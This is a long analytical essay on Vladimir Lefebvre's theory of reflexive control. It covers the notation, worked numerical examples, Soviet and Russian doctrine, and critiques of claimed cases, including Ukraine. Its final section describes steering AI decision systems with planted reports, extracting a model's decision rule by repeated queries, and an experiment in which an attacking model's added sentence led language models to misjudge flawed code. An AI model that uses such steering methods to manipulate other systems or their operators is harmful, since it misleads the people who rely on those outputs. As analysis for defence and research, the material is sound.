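# Reflexive control: Lefebvre's theory of steering an adversary's decisions, and its application to AI

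## What is reflexive control, and how did Lefebvre formalize it?

Reflexive control is a Soviet theory of how to lead an opponent, through his own reasoning, to a decision that someone else has chosen for him. Vladimir Lefebvre, a mathematician and psychologist, began developing it in the early 1960s at a computer center of the Soviet Defense Ministry. The controller supplies information and lets the target draw the conclusion, without giving orders or needing to use force. Chotikul (1986), in *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective*, a study for the US military, takes her definition from a report Lefebvre wrote in 1984, in which the controller conveys specially prepared information that inclines a partner or an opponent "to voluntarily make the predetermined decision".

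A basketball feint is a simple example of reflexive control, which Thomas (2004), in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military*, credits to the American analyst Clifford Reid. An attacker drops his left shoulder. The defender sees this, knows from experience that players follow their shoulders, and steps left to stay between the attacker and the basket. The attacker then goes right. He controlled the defender's decision without force, by choosing what the defender would see and letting him reason correctly from it.

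"Reflexive" here refers to reflection, or thought about thought, not to knee-jerk reactions. The attacker has to imagine the floor as the defender sees it.

Reflexive control can involve lying, but it doesn't have to. *Russian Utilization of Reflexive Control*, by Klarić and Mandić, quotes a 1967 passage in which Lefebvre defines reflexive control as the transfer of grounds for a decision from one party to another, and counts provocation, lying and deception among its results. The definition doesn't require the grounds to be false. OTH Journal's *Drop Zone Reflexive Control* (2017) gives an example in which the grounds were true. During the Revolutionary War, the American general Nathanael Greene split his army to force his British opponent, Cornwallis, into a decision that suited Greene. A lie also falls outside the theory if the liar isn't trying to bring about a particular decision.

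Maskirovka, the Russian military term for concealment, camouflage and deception, concerns what the enemy sees or fails to see. Hiding tanks under nets succeeds as maskirovka if the enemy doesn't find them, but it is part of reflexive control only if a commander worked out beforehand what the enemy would decide after finding nothing.

The closest American term is perception management, which means shaping what foreign audiences and leaders believe. Thomas distinguishes the two by their verbs, since one side hopes to manage and the other to control, but this is a thin distinction. A firmer one is that reflexive control has to lead to a decision, while perception management can stop at a belief. The controller therefore needs some account of how his target gets from the belief to the decision. In practice, the distinction is hard to maintain. In a sceptical Spanish study, *El Reflexive Control,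 entre la leyenda y la realidad*, Saíz Lasheras (2025) quotes Canadian defence research from 2018 that found parts of the concept difficult to separate from "regular" deception.

The definitions also disagree about borderline cases. In *The continuity and discontinuity of fundamental military concepts in Russian military thought*, Yüksel (2023) writes that the target must make the decision independently. The Russian colonel S. Leonenko, writing in 1995, added that the decision should be bad for the target. Chotikul includes a "destructive" variety, in which the controller only paralyzes or wrecks the enemy's procedures for making decisions. This fits poorly with her own definition, because a paralyzed enemy has not made a predetermined decision.

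### A dispute at a computer center

Soviet authorities at first rejected cybernetics, the science of control in complex systems, as a reactionary pseudoscience. Chotikul writes that they had accepted it by 1956 because they needed better technology and fewer serious mistakes in decision-making. In the early 1960s, Lefebvre worked at the First Computer Center of the Ministry of Defense, which was looking for ways to optimize military decisions. His group, led by Colonel Tkachenko, wrote algorithms for automation. His colleagues relied on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose outcomes depend on what others choose.

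In 1963 Lefebvre instead proposed a modeling system with one unit to simulate its user's decisions, another to simulate the adversary's, and a third to choose between the options. His colleagues objected on principle, arguing that a commander should go by the guaranteed result, the outcome he can secure whatever the enemy does. If his decision should not depend on the enemy's, a machine that imitates the enemy's thinking is unnecessary.

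Lefebvre answered with reflexive control. He argued that the adversary also bases his decisions on information about the arena of the conflict, both sides' troops, and their ability to fight. His opponent can influence the channels that carry this information, and so lead him to a decision that looks optimal to him but is in fact optimal for the opponent. The opponent can use a simulation of the adversary to work out what information to feed him.

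According to *Mathematical Models of Informational and Strategic Reflexion* (Novikov and Chkhartishvili, 2014), Lefebvre worked out an index notation in 1964 and introduced the term "reflexive games" in 1965. He published *Conflicting Structures* in 1967 and *Algebra of Conflict*, written with Georgy Smolyan, in 1968. Yüksel says academic research began in the 1970s as a response to American game theory. These books were published too early for that date to be right, though the link with game theory fits the quarrel at the computer center. At the end of the 1960s, a KGB agent named Panov wrote a classified report on the work, and by Lefebvre's account the subject became secret soon afterwards. Lefebvre left for the United States in 1974 and later worked at the University of California, Irvine, where he turned to the mathematics of ethical judgment. Umpleby describes the use of this later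 work in arms negotiations in *Vladimir Lefebvre's Theory of Two Systems of Ethical Cognition*.

Much of this history comes from Chotikul, who learned part of it from Lefebvre. By then he had good reason to want Americans to take his theory seriously, and she wanted that too. Saíz Lasheras tells readers to study Lefebvre's own books before hers.

### The notation

Suppose X commands a force that can attack north or south of a ridge. Y, the defender, has a single reserve and must post it on one side before the attack.

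Write T for the real situation: the ground, the roads, where the troops actually are. Tx is X's picture of T, and Ty is Y's. Each letter added on the right adds a mind. Txy is Y's picture of X's picture, or what Y thinks X sees. Tyx is X's picture of Y's picture, and Txyx is what X thinks Y thinks X sees. The last letter always names the person whose head we are in. (Newer Russian work runs the other way. In Novikov, Korepanov and Chkhartishvili (2018), in *Reflexion in mathematical models of decision-making*, the holder of the belief comes first.)

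Lefebvre got to such symbols from drawings. Петровский (2013), in *Космизм рефлексии Лефевра*, a published conversation between the two men, has him recalling that he first drew little men inside the heads of other little men, and then replaced the pictures with algebra. The gain is that the symbols add and multiply. If X sees only the ground, while Y sees the ground and also X's picture of it, the whole conflict is the sum

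T + Tx + (T + Tx)y = T + Tx + Ty + Txy.

Lefebvre called such a sum a polynomial. It is a compact list of who has what in mind, and it stays readable even when these views are nested too deeply to describe clearly in ordinary sentences.

Y's decision (Py) depends on Y's picture, goal (Gy), such as holding the ridge, and doctrine (Dy). Lefebvre uses "doctrine" to mean the rule by which a side turns its picture and goal into a decision, rather than a published manual. To predict Y's decision, X needs his own model of Y's picture, goal and doctrine (Tyx, Gyx and Dyx), from which he can compute Pyx, the decision he expects. Chotikul adds that the quality of Y's reasoning does not matter as long as X imitates it accurately.

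Lefebvre represents control with an arrow. Tyx → Ty means that the picture X wants Y to have, which until then existed only in X's head, becomes the picture Y actually has. X can transfer goals, doctrines and ready-made decisions to Y in the same way. Reid's list, which Thomas reprints, adds beliefs about the controller himself, which require one more index in the notation.

| Transfer | What X plants in Y | In the case of the ridge |
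|---|---|---|
| Tyx → Ty | A picture of the situation | Dummy tanks in the south look to Y like a build-up |
| Gyx → Gy | A goal | X threatens a southern town that Y cannot afford to lose |
| Dyx → Dy | A rule for deciding | After weeks of feints, Y learns to send his reserve wherever the shelling starts |
| Pyx → Py | The decision itself | An adviser whom Y trusts recommends guarding the south |
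| Txyx → Txy | A belief about what X sees | Y overhears X's staff complain that the northern road is impassable |
| Gxyx → Gxy | A belief about what X wants | Y finds a "lost" order that names the southern town as X's objective |

Chotikul judged that a target's goals and picture of the situation are easier to influence than the rest of its decision process. This is plausible because a single false report can change a picture, while a rule for deciding is built through training and presumably takes repetition to change.

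Leonenko used the term "filter" for the concepts, knowledge and experience with which a commander sorts true reports from false and useful ones from useless. The filter stands between T and Ty, and Lefebvre's indices have no separate letter for it. Leonenko considered finding and exploiting the filter's weak link to be the chief task of reflexive control. For example, dummy tanks work on a Y who trusts aerial photographs but not on one who never looks at them.

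Lefebvre's formalism is mathematically modest. Novikov and Chkhartishvili, who work on reflexive games themselves, describe his publications on the subject as qualitative discussions without a general concept of a solution. The criticism is fair, because the formula Tyx → Ty records what X would like to happen but not how likely it is, or what X should do if it might not happen. Russian critics whom Saíz Lasheras reports go further and call the model too abstract for practical use, since any model of an enemy's intentions is guesswork.

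### Rank of reflection

Lefebvre called the number of layers that a side takes into account its rank of reflection. At rank 0, X considers only the situation as he sees it, Tx. At rank 1, he also considers how Y sees it, Tyx, but assumes that Y does not consider how X sees it. At rank 2, he also considers how Y thinks X sees it, Txyx. Leonenko counted in much the same way, using the term "degrees of reflex".

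Lefebvre told Chotikul that American society as a whole had a rank of 0 and Soviet society a rank of 1, rising fast through deliberate education. This was his impression as an émigré, and he had not measured it. Measurements came from game theorists, who began to publish level-k models in the mid-1990s. Novikov and colleagues survey these models, in which a player of rank 0 chooses at random, a player of rank 1 makes the best reply to random play, a player of rank 2 makes the best reply to rank 1, and so on. Researchers estimate the share of players at each rank from choices that real people have made, and usually stop at rank 2.

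Chotikul and Thomas both report the Soviet view that the side with the higher rank has the advantage. A numerical example shows where this view is wrong.

### One reserve, two directions

Let these invented figures be X's chances of success at the ridge:

| | Y guards the north | Y guards the south |
|---|---|---|
| X attacks in the north | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| X attacks in the south | 0.7 | 0.2 |

Lefebvre's colleagues would have begun with the guaranteed result. If X simply settles on the north, he can count on no more than 0.3, and on the south, 0.2. He does better by leaving the choice to chance. Let p be the probability that he attacks in the north. His prospects are the same wherever Y puts the reserve when

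0.3p + 0.7(1 − p) = 0.9p + 0.2(1 − p),

which gives p = 5/11. Attacking in the north 5 times in 11, X succeeds with a probability of about 0.52, and nothing that Y knows or guesses about him can lower it. Y has a matching plan, which is to guard the north 7 times in 11, and it holds X to the same 0.52.

Now suppose X plants signs of a southern attack, leading Y to put the probability of one at 0.8. Y calculates that X would succeed with probability 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.34 if Y guards the south, and 0.62 if Y guards the north, so he guards the south. X then attacks in the north and succeeds with probability 0.9. Less convincing signs would also have worked, as long as Y put the probability of a southern attack above 6/11.

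If Y sees through the plan, he guards the north and X's result drops to 0.3. Let w be the probability that the deception works. The deception beats the guaranteed result when 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) > 0.52, or w > 4/11. A Y who ignored every sign and followed his own guaranteed plan would guard the south with exactly that probability, 4/11. So X loses nothing by trying the deception on an opponent who pays no attention to him, but he does lose if the opponent pays attention and draws the right conclusion.

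The last item on Reid's list is control over an opponent whose doctrine is game theory, and the ridge example shows how this could work even if the opponent sticks to the guaranteed result. Suppose X convinces Y that an attack on an unguarded south is certain to succeed (1.0 instead of 0.7). Y recalculates and starts guarding the north only half the time. X then attacks in the north, with a 0.6 chance of success. Y applied his rule correctly, but to a false table. The strongest part of Lefebvre's reply to his colleagues is that the guarantee depends on the accuracy of T.

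In the same example, the higher rank does not always win. Suppose X expects Y to see the southern signs as a trick and guard the north, so X attacks in the south. If X has judged Y correctly, his chance of success is 0.7. But if Y took the signs at face value, the reserve is waiting in the south and X's chance is 0.2, when a simpler plan would have given him 0.9. X does best when he is one step ahead of Y, and being two steps ahead can be worse than not being ahead at all. Chotikul warns controllers never to underestimate an enemy's rank, but overestimating it can do just as much harm.

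X will normally not find out which Y he faces until the attack begins. This matters for another of Chotikul's claims, that reflexive control can work without feedback, the information a controller uses to check and correct his effect on the target. She credits this finding to Soviet experiments but doesn't describe their design or results. The claim is sound in principle, and Novikov and Chkhartishvili likewise call feedback a key property of control but not a compulsory one. But a controller without feedback depends entirely on his model of the target, so if X has misjudged Y's filter, he cannot correct the error and try again.

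In a Russian naval journal in 1999, Captain First Rank F. Chausov proposed a way to measure this danger. According to Thomas, Chausov defined a plan's risk as the difference between its guaranteed and situational effectiveness. Guaranteed effectiveness is the lowest level the plan can fall to under any enemy action while one's own action stays fixed. Situational effectiveness is the level the commander projects for the course he has decided on. If X attacks in the north while showing signs of an attack in the south, these values are 0.3 and 0.9, so the risk is 0.6. (The 0.52 isn't used here because X gets it only by leaving his own action open.) If X attacks in the south while showing signs of an attack in the north, the values are 0.2 and 0.7, so the risk is 0.5.

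By Chausov's measure, the southern plan is less risky. But it beats the guaranteed result only if the deception works more than 7 times in 11, while the northern plan does so if the deception works more than 4 times in 11. The gap measures how much a commander can lose. To choose between the plans, he also needs to know how likely Y is to believe him. That requires evidence about Y, which neither Lefebvre's algebra nor Chausov's subtraction can provide.

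## How did Soviet officers and Timothy Thomas develop the theory, and does it work?

Soviet officers who took up Lefebvre's idea put knowledge of the target first. Colonel-General V. V. Druzhinin of the General Staff and D. S. Kontorov wrote that controlling an enemy requires deep knowledge of his politics, doctrine, forces and organization, and even of his commanders' emotional state. They named four main methods: camouflage, disinformation, demonstration (showing readiness to act) and stimulation (giving the enemy information that prompts a particular action). Their book, *Problems of Military Systems Engineering*, appeared in 1976, two years after K. V. Tarakanov's *Mathematics and Armed Conflict*. Chotikul credits the two books with raising military interest in reflexive control, which the KGB had already examined in its classified report at the end of the 1960s. She also reports a rumor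 that the KGB set up its own laboratory for the subject.

It is unclear how widely the theory spread. Chotikul writes that Soviet officers knew it well and that their handbooks often referred to it. But Thomas reports that when Major General M. D. Ionov began writing about it in the 1970s, hardly anyone would listen. No Soviet military encyclopedia listed "reflexive control", so the concept had no official recognition, and Ionov wrote about "control of the enemy" instead. Secrecy might explain the omission, but then the handbooks should have omitted the term too.

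### Ionov's four methods

By 1995 Ionov could use the term openly. In the journal *Military Thought* he sorted the means of reflexive control into four groups, which Thomas describes as a checklist for commanders. The ridge from the previous section, where X attacks and Y has one reserve to post in the north or the south, can illustrate them:

| Method | One of Ionov's examples | At the ridge |
|---|---|---|
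| Power pressure | Issuing an ultimatum | X demands the surrender of the southern town, and Y dares not leave it unguarded |
| False information about the situation | Displaying weakness in a strong place | X makes his best brigade, in the north, look like a supply depot |
| Influence on the decision algorithm | Publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine | X's field manual tells officers never to attack over ground like that in the north |
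| Altered decision time | Starting combat unexpectedly | X opens fire in the south at dawn, before Y's scouts have returned from the north |

Ionov warned that the enemy may discover an attempt at reflexive control and respond with one of his own. He also warned that better reconnaissance makes discovery more likely and that a coalition is harder to control than a single state. He thought an attempt was more likely to succeed if the controller already knew the enemy's original plan.

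His list of pressures is much less careful. It includes limited strikes, forming coalitions and officially declaring war. In a naval journal that same year he added deliberate cruelty toward civilians or prisoners, and unrestricted submarine warfare. A government that gives in to such pressure has not decided "voluntarily" in any useful sense. A category this wide would also cover nearly everything that happens in a war.

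Colonel S. A. Komov widened reflexive control again in 1997 and renamed it "intellectual" methods of information warfare. Some of his additions are useful, such as pacification (passing off preparations for an attack as routine training) and division (convincing an enemy to act against his own coalition). He also included overload, or flooding the enemy with messages, but an overloaded commander might do anything, so this does not steer him toward a particular decision.

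The list Clifford Reid compiled from Soviet sources in 1987 also includes control over an opponent who is himself attempting reflexive control, which Ionov's list does not. If Y plants a false report and X pretends to believe it, Y will base his plans on a mistake that X isn't making.

### What Thomas added

Timothy Thomas of the US Army's Foreign Military Studies Office relied on Russian military journals and conversations with Russian officers for his 2004 article. He divided the theory's history into four periods: research (early 1960s to late 1970s), practical orientation (until the early 1990s), psychological and pedagogical (until the mid-1990s), and psycho-social (from the late 1990s). The boundaries are loose, since Druzhinin and Kontorov were already claiming in 1976, during the research period, that the theory was widely used in diplomacy, politics and administration.

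Thomas kept Chotikul's definition almost word for word but added that the theory works against computer-based decision-makers as well as human ones. He thought it was most dangerous when used against a whole state's decision-making.

His later work covers broader uses of the theory. In *Russia's 21st Century Information War*, Thomas (2015) described a campaign to persuade people in Russia and abroad that Russia's territorial claims in Ukraine were legitimate. The campaign targeted whole populations, and it is much less clear what decision each of them was supposed to make. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019), a MITRE Corporation study for the US European Command, reviewed Russian definitions since 2002 and about twenty uses of the idea, from arms negotiations to satellites.

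The core of the definition hardly changed in those years, but what else it covered changed a good deal. One Russian definition from 2013 includes forcing the enemy to make "irrational decisions", without specifying which. In 2015 two military authors proposed a dedicated staff to study opponents and send them "information packets", messages tailored to how a particular enemy makes decisions. In 2017 Chausov, whose risk measure the previous section described, listed computer viruses and electronic jamming among the techniques.

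Thomas himself stretched the idea. In 2012, supporters of the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny received emails promising instructions for a rally against Putin, with an attachment containing malware that overwrote their files. Thomas counts this as reflexive control because the recipients opened the attachment for their own reasons while doing what the sender wanted. The case fits the definition, but the same reasoning would make every email scam an example of reflexive control.

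In another passage, Thomas says the military author V. L. Makhnin was writing in 2013 "about the conflict in Ukraine" when he described how to strangle an enemy in a "friendly" embrace. Thomas wonders whether Russia did this to President Poroshenko of Ukraine during truce talks, but he is matching a general remark to a later event. Makhnin can't have been writing about that conflict, because his article appeared in the first issue of *Military Thought* for 2013, many months before the Kyiv protests began and more than a year before Russia annexed Crimea.

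### Successes without a count of failures

At the ridge, deception was worth trying if it worked more than 4 times in 11. A commander who has heard of five successes also needs to know the number of attempts, because five successes in six attempts would justify trying it and five in fifty would not. The literature on reflexive control mostly describes successes. In *Russian reflexive control*, a report for Canada's defence research agency, Giles, Sherr and Seaboyer (2018) set out to ask in what instances it had been successfully applied, but did not ask the same about failures.

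A convincing case of reflexive control would need a record of the decision the controller wanted, evidence that his information reached the target, and a reason to think the target would otherwise have decided differently. The best-known cases lack at least one of these.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union paraded fake intercontinental missiles in front of foreign military attachés, who were sure to report them. The GR-1, which appeared in Red Square in 1965, came from a project that the Soviets had abandoned the year before. According to Thomas, the Soviets also planted supporting evidence for Western intelligence to find, and hoped that Western scientists would waste years trying to copy weapons that didn't exist. His source is a 1999 Moscow newspaper article. The parades took place, but Thomas names no Western laboratory that wasted time on such research and no budget that changed.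 The plan could have backfired, since a government that overestimates its rival's missiles may well build more of its own.

Some Russians believe the United States used reflexive control against them with the Strategic Defense Initiative. In their view, President Reagan's plan for a missile defence lured the Soviet Union into a race it could not afford. Thomas reports this belief but gives no figures showing how much the program changed Soviet spending. The belief is also comfortable for the losing side, because it blames an enemy's cunning for an economic failure that had other causes. Even if Moscow did overspend in response, Washington may simply have wanted a missile defence. By the time Thomas wrote, some Russians had begun to suspect that information warfare was another American trick to make them waste money.

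In the autumn of 1993, opponents of President Yeltsin occupied the parliament building in Moscow and refused to leave. In Thomas's account, the security services let demonstrators overrun a police communications post, then broadcast a staged conversation on an unused frequency. In it, two senior officers discussed an imminent assault and the killing of "the Chechen", meaning the speaker of parliament, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Minutes later, Khasbulatov and his ally Alexander Rutskoi appeared on the balcony and urged the crowd to seize the Ostankino television station, which gave Yeltsin a reason to move against them.

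Thomas heard all this from a single Interior Ministry lieutenant in Moscow in 1994. The account doesn't establish that Khasbulatov or Rutskoi heard the broadcast. They might have sent the crowd to the television station anyway, since they were in the middle of a revolt and the large crowd outside had just overcome the police. Thomas says the operation was meant to get the occupiers out of the building. He concludes that it worked, even though the two men on the balcony sent the crowd outside instead.

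In August 1995 a mortar shell killed dozens of people at a market in Sarajevo, and news organizations quickly blamed Bosnian Serb forces. Colonel Andrei Demurenko, the Russian chief of staff of the UN's Sarajevo sector, disputed this, citing crater analysis. He did not rule out that Serbs had fired the shell, but he believed someone had staged the incident to mislead decision-makers. Thomas presents the incident as a memorable example of reflexive control "from a Russian perspective" and adds that an American and a Canadian officer backed Demurenko.

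The UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia came to the opposite conclusion. In 2007 its judges convicted Dragomir Milošević, the commander of the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo, and found that his corps had fired the shell. The judges who convicted the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić in 2016 made the same finding, after Demurenko had testified for the defence. NATO began a bombing campaign two days after the attack, but it had decided weeks earlier to answer attacks on Sarajevo with air strikes. The attack was probably not staged, and NATO had largely made its decision beforehand, so this case should not count as an example of reflexive control.

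### Did Russia steer the West over Ukraine?

Maria Snegovaya makes the most ambitious claim, about the years after 2014. She writes in *Putin's Information Warfare In Ukraine* (Institute for the Study of War, 2015) that Moscow skillfully used reflexive control to persuade the United States and its European allies to "remain largely passive" while Russia tried to dismantle Ukraine.

Western governments had many reasons of their own for restraint. Ukraine was not a member of NATO, Russia had nuclear weapons, and much of Europe bought Russian gas. They did impose sanctions, which Moscow presumably did not want. Russian messages may have strengthened the case for caution, but to show that they caused the restraint, one would have to know what these governments would have done without them. In *When Russia Deceived Itself*, Wadenstrom interprets Russia's warnings about "red lines" since 2022 as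 reflexive control. This interpretation has the same problem, because a government that hesitates after a nuclear threat may have judged the danger correctly.

A chapter in *Countering Online Propaganda and Extremism* concedes that explanations of this kind largely remain "informed speculation" without a credible framework to validate them, and then uses reflexive control as that framework. But a theory of how steering would work can't establish that anyone was steered; at most, it can help an investigator decide what evidence to look for.

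### Overrated, or too elastic to test?

The Canadian report is more sceptical than its research questions suggest. In passages that Saíz Lasheras quotes, Giles and colleagues conclude that it is "rather easy to overestimate" the success of these campaigns, and that observers can mistake separate activities for one coordinated effort. They call reflexive control fragile, and fairly easy to counter once its target has identified it. They advise Canada's forces against most uses of it.

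Saíz Lasheras goes further, arguing that no serious planner would rely on reflexive control at the scale of whole societies, where a tiny difference in the input can produce an enormous difference in the result. He thinks it makes sense as a relative of game theory, for modelling bounded situations with a few decision-makers. He also recommends work by Konyshev and Parfenov (2019), who argue against the idea that Russia used it in Crimea. His article is polemical and relies on disputed accounts of the 2014 Kyiv uprising, which he calls a coup, but his argument about scale does not depend on those accounts.

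Saíz Lasheras makes his strongest argument in response to two Finnish researchers, Katri Pynnöniemi and Minna Jokela. They noticed that Russian authors writing about hybrid war never mention reflexive control, and proposed that the debate itself might be a form of strategic deception. Saíz Lasheras prefers the simpler explanation that the theory plays no part in that debate. He cites the American Sovietologist Raymond Garthoff, who argued that misleading their own officers merely to mislead Americans would have done the Soviets too much harm. Garthoff's point also counts against a claim in Thomas's 2019 study that Russia's published military doctrine may be a reflexive control operation. If it were, the military journals from which Thomas learned the theory might be deceptive too.

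Chotikul had set the pattern in 1986. She admitted that she couldn't prove her hypotheses and that there might be no threat at all. But she also wrote that appearing to pose no threat is probably the main element of reflexive control, so Soviet friendliness was no reason to relax. By that reasoning, hostility and friendliness were both evidence for her hypotheses, and no Soviet behaviour could have counted against them. She also described Soviet research into psychic influence at a distance as a highly developed application of the theory.

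Later authors have loosened the concept in other ways. *Reflexive Control and Cognitive Vulnerability in the 2016 U.S. Presidential Election* applies it even where Russia lacked a deep understanding of the American public. Lefebvre's theory requires the controller to have a model of the target, so this version keeps very little of it. OTH Journal applies the term to historical campaigns, including Grant's around Vicksburg in the American Civil War. If Grant practiced reflexive control a century before Lefebvre, his success is evidence for good generalship and doesn't show what the theory adds. Thomas notes in a footnote that the first seven of Reid's ten categories are essentially principles of deception.

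Denys Kolesnyk complains that some Western researchers treat reflexive control as another name for information warfare, when reflexive control is only one tool of information warfare. He also complains that analysts seem to compete for the most original label. Thomas (2019), in *Russian Military Thought*, makes a related complaint about "hybrid" war, a Western concept that he thinks analysts wrongly project onto Russia.

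Defenders of reflexive control have a reasonable reply, though it is more modest than the claims about Ukraine. De Goeij (2023), in *Reflexive Control*, treats it as a way to change how an opponent perceives his options and their value to him, and suggests that its elements could help structure the analysis of strategic behaviour. Chotikul similarly argued that even if reflexive control never became a science, it would force planners to think through an enemy's moves from his point of view. The theory can be useful as a checklist even without a record of success, but analysts go wrong when they treat a match with the checklist as proof that an operation took place.

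In the 2019 MITRE study, Thomas advises "always" considering the possibility of reflexive control when examining Russian operations. But suspicion can also lead to mistakes. In the ridge example, a Y who dismisses real signs of a southern attack as a trick leaves the south unguarded.

### The invasion of 2022

Lists of reflexive control attempts rarely include failures, but one covering the full-scale invasion of Ukraine does. Jelmar de Kievit, a second lieutenant in the Netherlands Marine Corps, compiled it for a 2023 article in the *Militaire Spectator* based on his bachelor thesis. He took eleven mechanisms from Komov, added a twelfth called disruption, and found nine of the twelve in the months before the invasion and the first phase of the war. He concluded that they "mostly failed".

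Russian media had portrayed President Zelensky as a Nazi, a drug addict and an American puppet, but civilians in the largely Russian-speaking south dug trenches against the invaders. De Kievit interprets Putin's earlier essay on the unity of Russians and Ukrainians partly as an attempt to discourage Ukrainians from fighting, but so many volunteered that the army turned some away for lack of weapons. Appeals to Ukrainian officers to overthrow their government produced no coup. Hackers broadcast a fake video of Zelensky surrendering, but it did little harm because it was poorly made and he answered it quickly.

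De Kievit sees one possible success in Russia's troop exercises near the border and the warships it sailed openly from the Baltic to the Black Sea, which drew attention to the Donbas and the southeast. Ukraine kept its best units near the Donbas, and Russian troops outnumbered the defenders around Kyiv by twelve to one. But Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years and already had good reason to keep its best units there. De Kievit also sees Ukraine's withdrawal from Sievierodonetsk, about a week after it rejected a Russian ultimatum, as a possible effect of the destruction of Mariupol, though an army that is almost surrounded has reason to withdraw anyway.

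Russia's clearest effects came from disruption, the mechanism he added himself. Hackers cut off a satellite network that the Ukrainian military used, and jamming hampered air defences so badly that Ukraine's air force had to take over their work. These attacks did their damage by breaking equipment, so they belong with Chotikul's "destructive" variety of reflexive control.

De Kievit argues that the failure in 2022 is no reason to dismiss the theory, since Russia can learn from its mistakes and the Ukrainians may have grown more alert after Crimea. He is right that one failed campaign can't refute a method. But he also calls reflexive control "very successful" in Crimea, and one success doesn't prove that a method works, especially when critics dispute that Russia used it at all.

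His strongest evidence is a bloodied vest found in Bucha, outside Kyiv. It belonged to a member of OMON, the Russian riot police, whom Russia had sent in with the front-line troops to control crowds in Kyiv after the city's expected capture. Whether or not Russia's planners were thinking of Lefebvre, they had badly misjudged what Ukrainians would decide to do.

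## Are AI decision-support and autonomous systems especially easy to steer this way?

Colonel Leonenko, who described the filter through which a commander sorts his information, thought computers could make reflexive control either harder or easier. In his 1995 article, as Thomas summarizes it, he argued that a computer's speed and accuracy can expose a deception, but that its lack of human intuition may lead it to accept something that would make an experienced officer suspicious. Leonenko added that armies now had to act against reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems as well as people, and that these machines don't detect the things a person reacts to. Some older methods, such as frightening a commander with an ultimatum, therefore don't work on them.

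Both effects could occur in the same system. In the earlier example of the ridge, Y's computer might calculate that the tanks massing in the south are burning no fuel and must be dummies. But it might also treat a "lost" order as genuine when any staff officer would find it too convenient.

Thomas's example is Kosovo, where Yugoslav forces fooled NATO's sensors and NATO fired at decoys. He separates the sensors from the people who turn sensor data into decisions, and asks how manipulating the sensors affects those people. The example is weak evidence about AI because people approved the targets. Thomas also doesn't say how many decoys NATO hit, or what else it would have hit without them.

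### Breaking a system or steering it

An AI decision-support system sorts information, assesses a situation or recommends actions to a person who decides. An autonomous system acts without waiting for that person. An opponent can attack both kinds of system with adversarial inputs, which are data he alters or plants to produce a wrong output. In a well-known example, which Harvard's Belfer Center used in 2019, a piece of tape on a stop sign makes an AI system classify the sign as a green light.

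The tape exploits a fault in recognition, which engineers can try to correct. A person would see a stop sign with tape on it. In reflexive control proper, the system works as its designers intended and reaches the decision the controller wants because he chose the grounds for it. A program that correctly reads a planted report of tanks in the south and sends the reserve there has no recognition fault to correct.

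Singer and Graham (2025) report in *To China's War Planners, AI is Just Another Thing to Deceive* that Chinese troops learn to change how vehicles look to cameras, radar and heat sensors, to feed false data to an opponent's AI, and to swamp its computers with noise. Noise only disables a computer, but false data, such as a well-placed phantom target, can send the opponent's forces to a place the Chinese commander has chosen.

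Two US Army officers, Mark Askew and Antonio Salinas, recommend steering an enemy with accurate information. In the Modern War Institute's *Timeless Lessons from Cannae to D-Day*, they argue that commanders can no longer hide their forces from modern sensors and should instead shape how an enemy and his AI interpret what those sensors detect. At Cannae in 216 BCE, Hannibal put his weaker troops in the center of his line. The Romans could see nearly everything, and saw it accurately, but they attacked the center and his stronger troops closed in from the sides.

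Askew and Salinas also suggest overwhelming an enemy's AI with false signals until commanders stop trusting it. That would work against their first suggestion, since an attacker can't steer commanders through a program they ignore.

### A program at the ridge

Suppose a program now decides where Y's reserve goes. It sends the reserve south if its estimated probability of a southern attack exceeds 6/11, or about 0.55. Its starting estimate is 0.4. X intends to attack in the north, so he plants reports of activity in the south. The program treats each report as 1.5 times as likely if the attack is coming in the south as otherwise.

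An estimate of 0.4 means odds of 2 to 3, and each report multiplies the odds by 1.5. One report brings the estimate to 0.5, which isn't enough. Two reports give

2/3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 3/2,

or a probability of 0.6. The reserve goes south, and X's chance of success in the north rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The program calculated correctly, but it assumed that nobody had planted the reports. To exploit this, X needed to know only three numbers: the starting estimate, the weight of a report and the threshold.

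Now suppose Y's programmers expect deception. True reports point south with probability 0.6 if the attack is southern and 0.4 if it is northern, which is where the figure of 1.5 comes from. The new program assumes that each report has an even chance of being a plant, and that plants always point south. The probability that a report points south is then

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 if the attack is southern, and

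0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7 if it is northern.

Each southern report now multiplies the odds by only 8/7. Four reports bring the estimate to 0.53 and five bring it to 0.57, so the deception still works despite the suspicion, but X needs five reports instead of two.

Suspicion can also lead to the wrong choice when the reports are honest. Suppose the attack really is southern, X plants no reports, and six of ten reports point south. The trusting program's estimate is 0.6, so it correctly guards the south. The suspicious program discounts the six southern reports but gives the four northern ones full weight, because it is built on the assumption that X would never plant those. Its estimate falls to 0.23, so it guards the north. If X knows how the program works, he can attack in the south without deceiving anyone and succeed with probability 0.7.

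The programmers could instead assume an even chance that X controls the whole channel, so that either all the reports are plants or none are. Then no number of unanimous southern reports would make the program move the reserve. Two would raise its estimate to 0.44, but more would lower it, because genuine reports would eventually disagree. X could defeat this program too, by planting three southern reports and one northern one. Because of the northern report, the program would treat all four as genuine, and its estimate would rise to 0.6.

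In each version, X wins because he knows the rule. The claim that AI is especially easy to steer therefore depends first on whether an opponent can learn how a system makes its decisions. It also depends on whether he can influence the system's inputs, whether many copies make the same mistake, whether operators defer to the output, and whether they have time to check it.

### Learning how the machine decides

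Leonenko's controller had to study an enemy commander's habits, experience and psychology. An opponent facing software may instead be able to steal a copy, or query it repeatedly and record its answers. The Forge, an Australian Defence Department website, calls the second method an extraction attack. Rosen and Anderson-Samways note in *AI Decision Support Systems* that some military systems rely partly on commercial AI models. An opponent could practice on the public version of such a model, though the military version may behave differently.

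A recent experiment shows how much such practice helps. In *The One-Pixel of Reasoning*, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave eighteen language models 1,000 biomedical questions and 1,000 pieces of code to check for security flaws. Whenever a model answered correctly, an attacking model added one sentence to the evidence, leaving the original evidence in place. The added sentence was supposed to be true and to leave the correct answer unchanged. In one case, the attacking model added that the code wrote to memory safely, which led the other model to declare the code safe even though it had a different flaw.

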